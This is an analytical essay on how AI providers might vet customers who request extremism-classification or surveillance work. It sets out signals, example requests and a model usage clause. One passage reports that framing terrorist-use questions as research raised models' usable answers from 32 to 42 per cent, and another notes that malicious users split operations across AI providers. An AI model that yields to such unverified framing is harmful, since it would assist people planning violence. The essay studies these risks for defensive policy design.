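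An exile group that loses access to American models can still use open Chinese ones, but these may serve it badly on the subjects it cares about most. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that refusals by Chinese-developed models were sensitive to China's domestic politics. The study did not find a distinctively political pattern of refusal across Chinese models as a group, and its design can't show whether Chinese regulation explains this sensitivity.

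### Could vetted access work?

An AI provider can reduce wrongful refusals by checking who its customers are and then relaxing some safeguards for them. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Applicants who meet the criteria can get adjusted safeguards in fields where automatic blocks would otherwise stop legitimate work.

There is a good argument for a similar programme in counter-extremism, because models currently respond to claims they can't check. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models. According to Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 32 per cent produced usable information, rising to 42 per cent when researchers framed the same questions as research. Tech Against Terrorism considers these results a conservative minimum, since the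 test used single questions in English and covered 26 of its 151 use cases. Training models to distrust anyone who mentions research would hurt real researchers. With vetting, a person at the company checks the claim once, so the model's response no longer depends on an unverified one.

But the existing programmes don't transfer easily. In cybersecurity, a tester can show that the owner of a system has agreed to the test, but the people whose posts a counter-extremism classifier reads have not agreed, and nobody can consent for them. Checking identity alone would also let in the wrong applicants, because a Chinese state security bureau could prove its identity. The vetting would have to examine the work, including the target definition, the labelling instructions and what happens to the people the system flags.

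Small exile groups would find it hardest to qualify. Some have no legal registration because their government dissolved them, as Russia did with Memorial, and some have staff who hide their names to protect relatives at home. An established organisation that knows them could vouch for them, but the company would have to confirm this through contact details it found independently, since the Emirati operation set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. A list of vetted exile groups would also be useful to the governments they fled, so the company should collect as little information as it can and delete documents after checking them.

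The programme should relax only the safeguards that hinder reading and classifying violent material. An approved researcher could have Claude translate bomb threats or invent recruitment posts for a classifier, but would still need a separate legal and ethical basis for tracking named people. Anthropic's bans on tracking and on building surveillance tools should apply to vetted customers too. These limits would reduce the damage if the company approves a persecutor by mistake or if somebody steals an approved customer's credentials. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used one victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks.

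Vetting would also give the company a named person to call before it closes an account. If a moderator's requests begin to look like a state contractor's, a short call could show that a new project accounts for the change and prevent a wrongful ban. It might also expose a customer who can't explain why the project needs home addresses.

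## How would the signals be applied to a request?

An AI company that asks a customer why a project needs home addresses has to know which answers should reassure it. Sellers of cameras, phone-tracking equipment and data-analysis software have faced this problem for longer, and governments have written checklists for them.

### What sellers of surveillance tools already check

The US State Department published a detailed checklist on 30 September 2020. Sellers don't have to follow it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which licenses American exports, refers exporters to it. The checklist covers sales to foreign governments, and to private buyers close to them, of anything that can monitor people, even if nobody designed it for that.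 The law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) lists the warning signs, which include these:

- The buyer's country has vague surveillance laws, or counter-terrorism laws that unduly restrict free expression.
- Its laws or policies single people out for their religion, political opinion or origin.
- No independent court or similar body oversees the agency.
- The agency has misused similar products.
- The stated buyer is probably not the only user.

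One warning sign need not end a sale. The department told sellers to weigh it with the others and with the circumstances.

Binding EU rules require exporters to notify the authorities if they are aware that a cyber-surveillance product is intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations, even if it is not on the EU's control list. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), being "aware" means having positive knowledge, so a possibility of misuse is not enough. But exporters must also take steps to find out, so they can't avoid the duty by not asking. When the guidelines came out, SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, noted that authorities had made little use of the rule, probably because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Businesses had asked for case studies, but the guidelines contain none.

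The 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to every company in every country. Under them, companies should judge a harm by its scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied, and deal first with harms that delay would make irreversible. Where local law conflicts with human rights, a company should respect those rights as far as it can.

Most of the questions about the buyer carry over to AI services, but the EU's test of the product does not, because it covers only items whose main purpose is covert surveillance, and that is not the main purpose of Claude or ChatGPT. Under the guidelines, a whole system that includes AI could qualify. A European contractor exporting a finished tool for tracking Uyghurs might therefore have to notify the authorities, while the company whose model helped write the code probably would not. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank,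 objected to a draft of the American guidance, arguing that "surveillance" describes how people use a product more than the product itself. That is plainly true of language models, so an AI company should ask about the task.

AI companies have more control after a sale than most equipment sellers do. The State Department advised sellers to prefer cloud access to permanent installation, so that they could cut off a customer who misused the product. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell mainly through cloud access, but a developer that publishes its model for download can't cut off people who misuse it.

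The department also recommended a channel through which outsiders can report misuse, anonymously if they wish. AI companies need one because the people a system flags are not their customers. Under the American guidance, sellers that receive a credible and significant complaint should also restrict or disable the product until they have investigated. This step is riskier because persecutors who file mass complaints against exiles could exploit it.

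An AI company has too many customers to question them all. The Guiding Principles allow a company in that position to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. Here, the greatest risk comes from requests that would identify people or send results to a state.

General guidance on AI is little help here. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published due diligence guidance for responsible AI in February 2026. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, criticises the guidance for not addressing governments as users of AI and as potential misusers in repressive regimes.

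### The signals in one table

The three main signals are how targets are defined, the legal context and oversight. An AI company also needs to know what the system analyses, where the data comes from and what happens to the people it flags.

| Signal | Points to legitimate work | Points to repression | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target definition | Violence, threats or incitement, with labelled examples that match | Belief, identity, dissent or undefined "extremism" | The AI company, from the request and a sample of labels |
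| Unit of analysis | Posts, or groups and trends | Named people, their relatives and contacts | The AI company, from the output the customer wants |
| Data sources | A platform's own posts, public channels, or records covered by a specific court order | Bulk phone, travel or household records | The AI company in part, from the code; data protection authorities |
| Legal context | Laws that require violence or incitement, and courts that sometimes acquit | Laws that cover peaceful conduct, and courts that almost always convict | Outside lawyers and human rights groups, from statutes and judgments |
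| Consequence for those flagged | A deleted post, a published study, or an open trial | Secret files, detention, or pressure on relatives | Journalists, exile groups and former detainees; the customer's contract with its client |
| Oversight | A judge or regulator who has refused requests or reversed decisions | Reviewers who answer to the agency | The overseer, if the company contacts it independently |

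A model can often judge the first two signals from a single message. The others usually require a member of staff, and sometimes an outside expert. Staff should weigh the answers rather than count how many fall in each column, because a belief-based target can be reason enough to refuse, while an unusual data source may only call for another question. The company should want more proof of oversight when a wrongly flagged person would face worse consequences.

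### Four requests

The first two requests below are hypothetical. The third uses the wording of a proposal that OpenAI reported in October 2025 after banning the user. The fourth is a hypothetical request from British police about Palestine Action.

| Signal | Video platform | University | Contractor | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target definition | Uyghur posts that incite violence | Recruitment by armed groups | "Extremist speech, and ethnic, religious, and political content" | Support for a banned protest group |
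| Unit of analysis | Posts | Themes across many channels | Posts | Named people and their contacts |
| Data sources | Its own users' posts | Public channels | Six social media platforms | Seized phones and public posts |
| Legal context | Its published rules | Data protection law | Chinese law on extremism | A ban that Parliament approved, now before the Supreme Court |
| Consequence | Deletion, with an appeal | A published study | Not stated | Arrest and possibly prison |
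| Oversight | Appeals and published figures | An ethics committee | None described | Courts and an independent reviewer |

For the video platform, the deciding signal is what happens after a post is flagged. A persecutor could copy the platform's definition of extremism, but would also need to know who wrote the posts. The AI company should ask whether any government receives the flags, and should help if they stay inside the moderation system.

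Whether the university's request is legitimate depends on whether it analyzes themes or individuals. Its researchers want to know how recruiters approach teenagers, and they can learn that by counting themes across channels without keeping names. They can replace usernames with codes before any text reaches the model. They can also use a broader definition than the platform does, since nobody will be punished based on it. But if they quote a post word for word, anyone with a search engine may be able to find its author, so they should paraphrase where they can. The company should also ask who will receive the underlying data, because a police force that funded the study might want the accounts rather than the findings.

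The contractor's definition of its targets is reason enough to refuse. The request covers ethnic, religious and political content as well as extremist speech, so the tool would collect posts about a festival or an election. The Council of the EU warns that analysing internet traffic by ethnic, religious or political traits can produce a "comprehensive human and social mapping of a country" that helps a government repress people. The Washington Times (2025) lists the platforms as X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. China blocks most of these, so many of the people posting would be abroad or evading the block.

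The company can refuse without knowing that the client was Chinese, and it should also refuse a contractor for an American sheriff who sends the same sentence. If the contractor returns a day later and narrows the request to "incitement to violence", staff should still have the first version on file, since it is better evidence of what the client ordered.

### Mapping the supporters of a banned group

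The police request is the hardest, and it is realistic. Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (November 2026) reported that police in Manchester had used tools from the company Cellebrite to collect messages from activists' phones. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools being developed with the data company Palantir that would let British investigators use AI to analyse phone data.

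The police have a good case, because the group had advised supporters to form secret cells and officers find cells by tracing contacts. At the Supreme Court, the government's lawyer said that people could still legally support Palestine and oppose Israel as long as they didn't back Palestine Action, according to the Associated Press's *London police make arrests outside court hearing Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). On that view, the map would target an organisation rather than an opinion.

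But most of the "supporters" would be people who held up signs. Novara Media's *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026) cites Home Office figures showing 3,867 arrests for terrorism-related activity in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before, with 94 per cent linked to the ban. The remaining 230 or so arrests roughly match the previous year's total, so the ban accounts for nearly the whole increase. A map would also reach well beyond the people arrested. If police searched 3,000 phones with 150 contacts each, and two-thirds of those contacts were duplicates, the map would still contain 150,000 people.

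The law could also change after the police have the map. Keenan and Smith (2026), in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action*, explain that the charges against people who held signs will fall away if the Supreme Court finds the ban unlawful. The police would still know whom they had found on the map.

No single signal is enough to decide this request. Legal context and oversight favour the police, while the target, the unit of analysis and the consequence count against the map. Current policies also differ. Anthropic forbids customers from tracking people's associations without consent, even during a police investigation. OpenAI requires approval for police work, and its ban on retaliation would not protect supporters of a banned group.

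A company could divide the request, helping officers trace the people who planned the break-in at RAF Brize Norton, with a court's authorisation, but waiting for the Supreme Court to rule before it considers the map. Waiting would hinder the police little if they could still get help with any specific plot. If the judges uphold the ban, some people will still think a company should never help to arrest someone for holding a sign, while others will think it should accept what a democracy's highest court has allowed.

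### A model clause

A usage policy could turn the signals into a short rule:

> You may not use our models to pick out people for investigation, punishment or pressure because of their identity, beliefs, peaceful dissent or peaceful associations, or to help a government suppress peaceful expression. This applies however any law classifies those people or that expression, and it covers building tools as well as using them. You may use our models to find, label and study material that incites, threatens or promotes serious violence. If a state authority will receive results that identify people, you need our approval first. We approve such work only if it concerns a specific crime that harms people or property, or a credible plan for one; an independent body has authorised it; and the people identified can challenge the authority's actions in court. You may always warn the authorities of an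 imminent threat to life.

The wording reflects these choices:

- "Pick out people for investigation, punishment or pressure" covers lists, rankings and watch systems. It leaves alone a Catholic dating app, which also selects people by religion. "Pressure" includes threats to relatives.
- "On the basis of" covers indirect signs. A contractor may say that the real target is violence and that giving up alcohol is only an indicator, but the system would still be selecting people by their religious practice.
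- "Peaceful" protects people who don't use, threaten or incite violence or damage property. Somebody who smashes a machine is not covered, but somebody who holds a sign praising them is. The clause therefore rules out the map of Palestine Action's supporters. A company that disagreed could add "unless a court has upheld a ban on the group", but Russian courts have upheld plenty of bans.
- "Help a government suppress" applies to a platform that obeys a ministry's order as well as to the ministry's own contractor. It doesn't stop a platform from enforcing its own rules. It would, however, prevent a platform from using the model to comply with Germany's ban on Nazi symbols where no violence is involved. A company could instead protect "expression that international human rights law protects", which is more accurate but harder for customers to apply.
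- "Whatever any law calls" them prevents a state from bringing its own definition of extremism into the policy.
- "Promotes" is looser than "incites", so the second paragraph covers propaganda that makes no direct call to attack. That is acceptable because the paragraph is about material. A customer who wants to act against the people who posted it still has to meet the rest of the clause.
- "Results that identify people" includes usernames, and counts for areas so small that they point to a few households.
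- "Harms people or property" excludes crimes of speech, membership and peaceful donation, but includes a bombing, an arson attack or a break-in at an air base.
- "Independent body" and "in court" name no country. An agency without either can't get approval, wherever it is.
- The last sentence is there because a moderator who finds a live bomb threat can't wait for an AI company's approval. EU law already requires platforms to report terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life.

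The clause is looser than Anthropic's policy when police have a judge's order, because Anthropic forbids customers to use its models even to suggest whom to investigate. It is stricter than OpenAI's principles when a government has made peaceful conduct illegal.

### Would it work?

Users can lie, so good answers alone would reassure a company too easily. Suppose one in five customers with extremism requests works for a persecutor, every honest customer gives good answers, and 60 per cent of those working for persecutors lie well enough to do the same. Among the customers with good answers, 13 per cent would still be working for persecutors. Asking six questions instead of one might hardly reduce this figure, because a customer who lies about the target will lie about oversight too.

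Outside evidence helps much more. Suppose the company also asks for a judge's order and confirms it with the court. If nine in ten honest customers can supply one, and only one in ten persecutors can, then persecutors make up less than 2 per cent of the customers who supply an order. In a country where judges sign whatever the police bring them, the order would be almost no evidence that a customer is honest. The requirement would also turn away one honest customer in ten, so the company should ask for an order only when a state will receive names.

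Liars can also divide their work among AI companies. OpenAI said in February 2026 that malicious users may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so one company may see only an innocent part. The clause can't prevent this, but it gives the company a clear reason to close the account when the purpose becomes apparent. Under the United Nations principles, asking questions also bears on the company's own responsibility, because the usual legal test for aiding a crime is whether the helper knowingly gave practical assistance that had a substantial effect. Due diligence doesn't automatically clear a company of liability, according to the principles.

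A deeper objection is that companies are not courts. OpenAI rightly says that it is "not elected" and is not the right institution to oversee how governments use AI, which is a good reason for a company not to decide who is guilty. But declining a contract convicts nobody, and the agency can look for another supplier. OpenAI also says that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee their use, so somebody at the company has to decide whether such a body exists.

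The objection is stronger when a few companies dominate the market, because their refusals begin to work like public law. These companies also have a stake in the outcome, since governments are large customers and can punish a supplier that refuses them. A company should therefore explain its refusals, have a different employee hear appeals, and publish its decisions with customers' details removed. ITIF added that many companies lack the capacity to judge whether a foreign agency will abuse a product. A small developer could refuse all work that identifies people to a state. The largest AI companies already employ investigators who trace state-linked surveillance projects.

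Firm rules will block some lawful policing. Under the clause, Germany's domestic intelligence service could not get help monitoring a peaceful movement that wants to abolish democracy, although German law allows the monitoring. Police also could not get help scanning public posts for supporters of a banned group, which requires no warrant in many democracies. The State Department's checklist offers some support for being stricter than national law, because under it a law enforcement purpose is legitimate only if it is consistent with the government's commitments under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Police could also still read the posts themselves. The clause would do the most harm where an early warning would have come from a peaceful group's private channel, and a company that adopts it has to accept that doing so may sometimes contribute to a missed attack.

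The last objection is that vague tests invite bias against some countries. The American checklist is open to this objection because it covers only sales to foreign governments and refers sellers to the State Department's reports on human rights in other countries. American police can fail the same tests. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, report that Philadelphia police scanned social media for posts opposing AI data centres. A system built for that would select its targets by their opinions. An AI company asked to help would have a conflict of interest, because it needs the data centres.

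A company can reduce this bias by hiding the customer's country from the person who judges the target definition and the unit of analysis. A second reviewer, who knows the country, can then consider its courts and what happens to people there. The company can also test its staff and its model by sending them the same request with only the customer's country changed. If they accept "undermining public order" from a customer in Ohio but reject it from one in Kazakhstan, they are judging the country instead of the definition.
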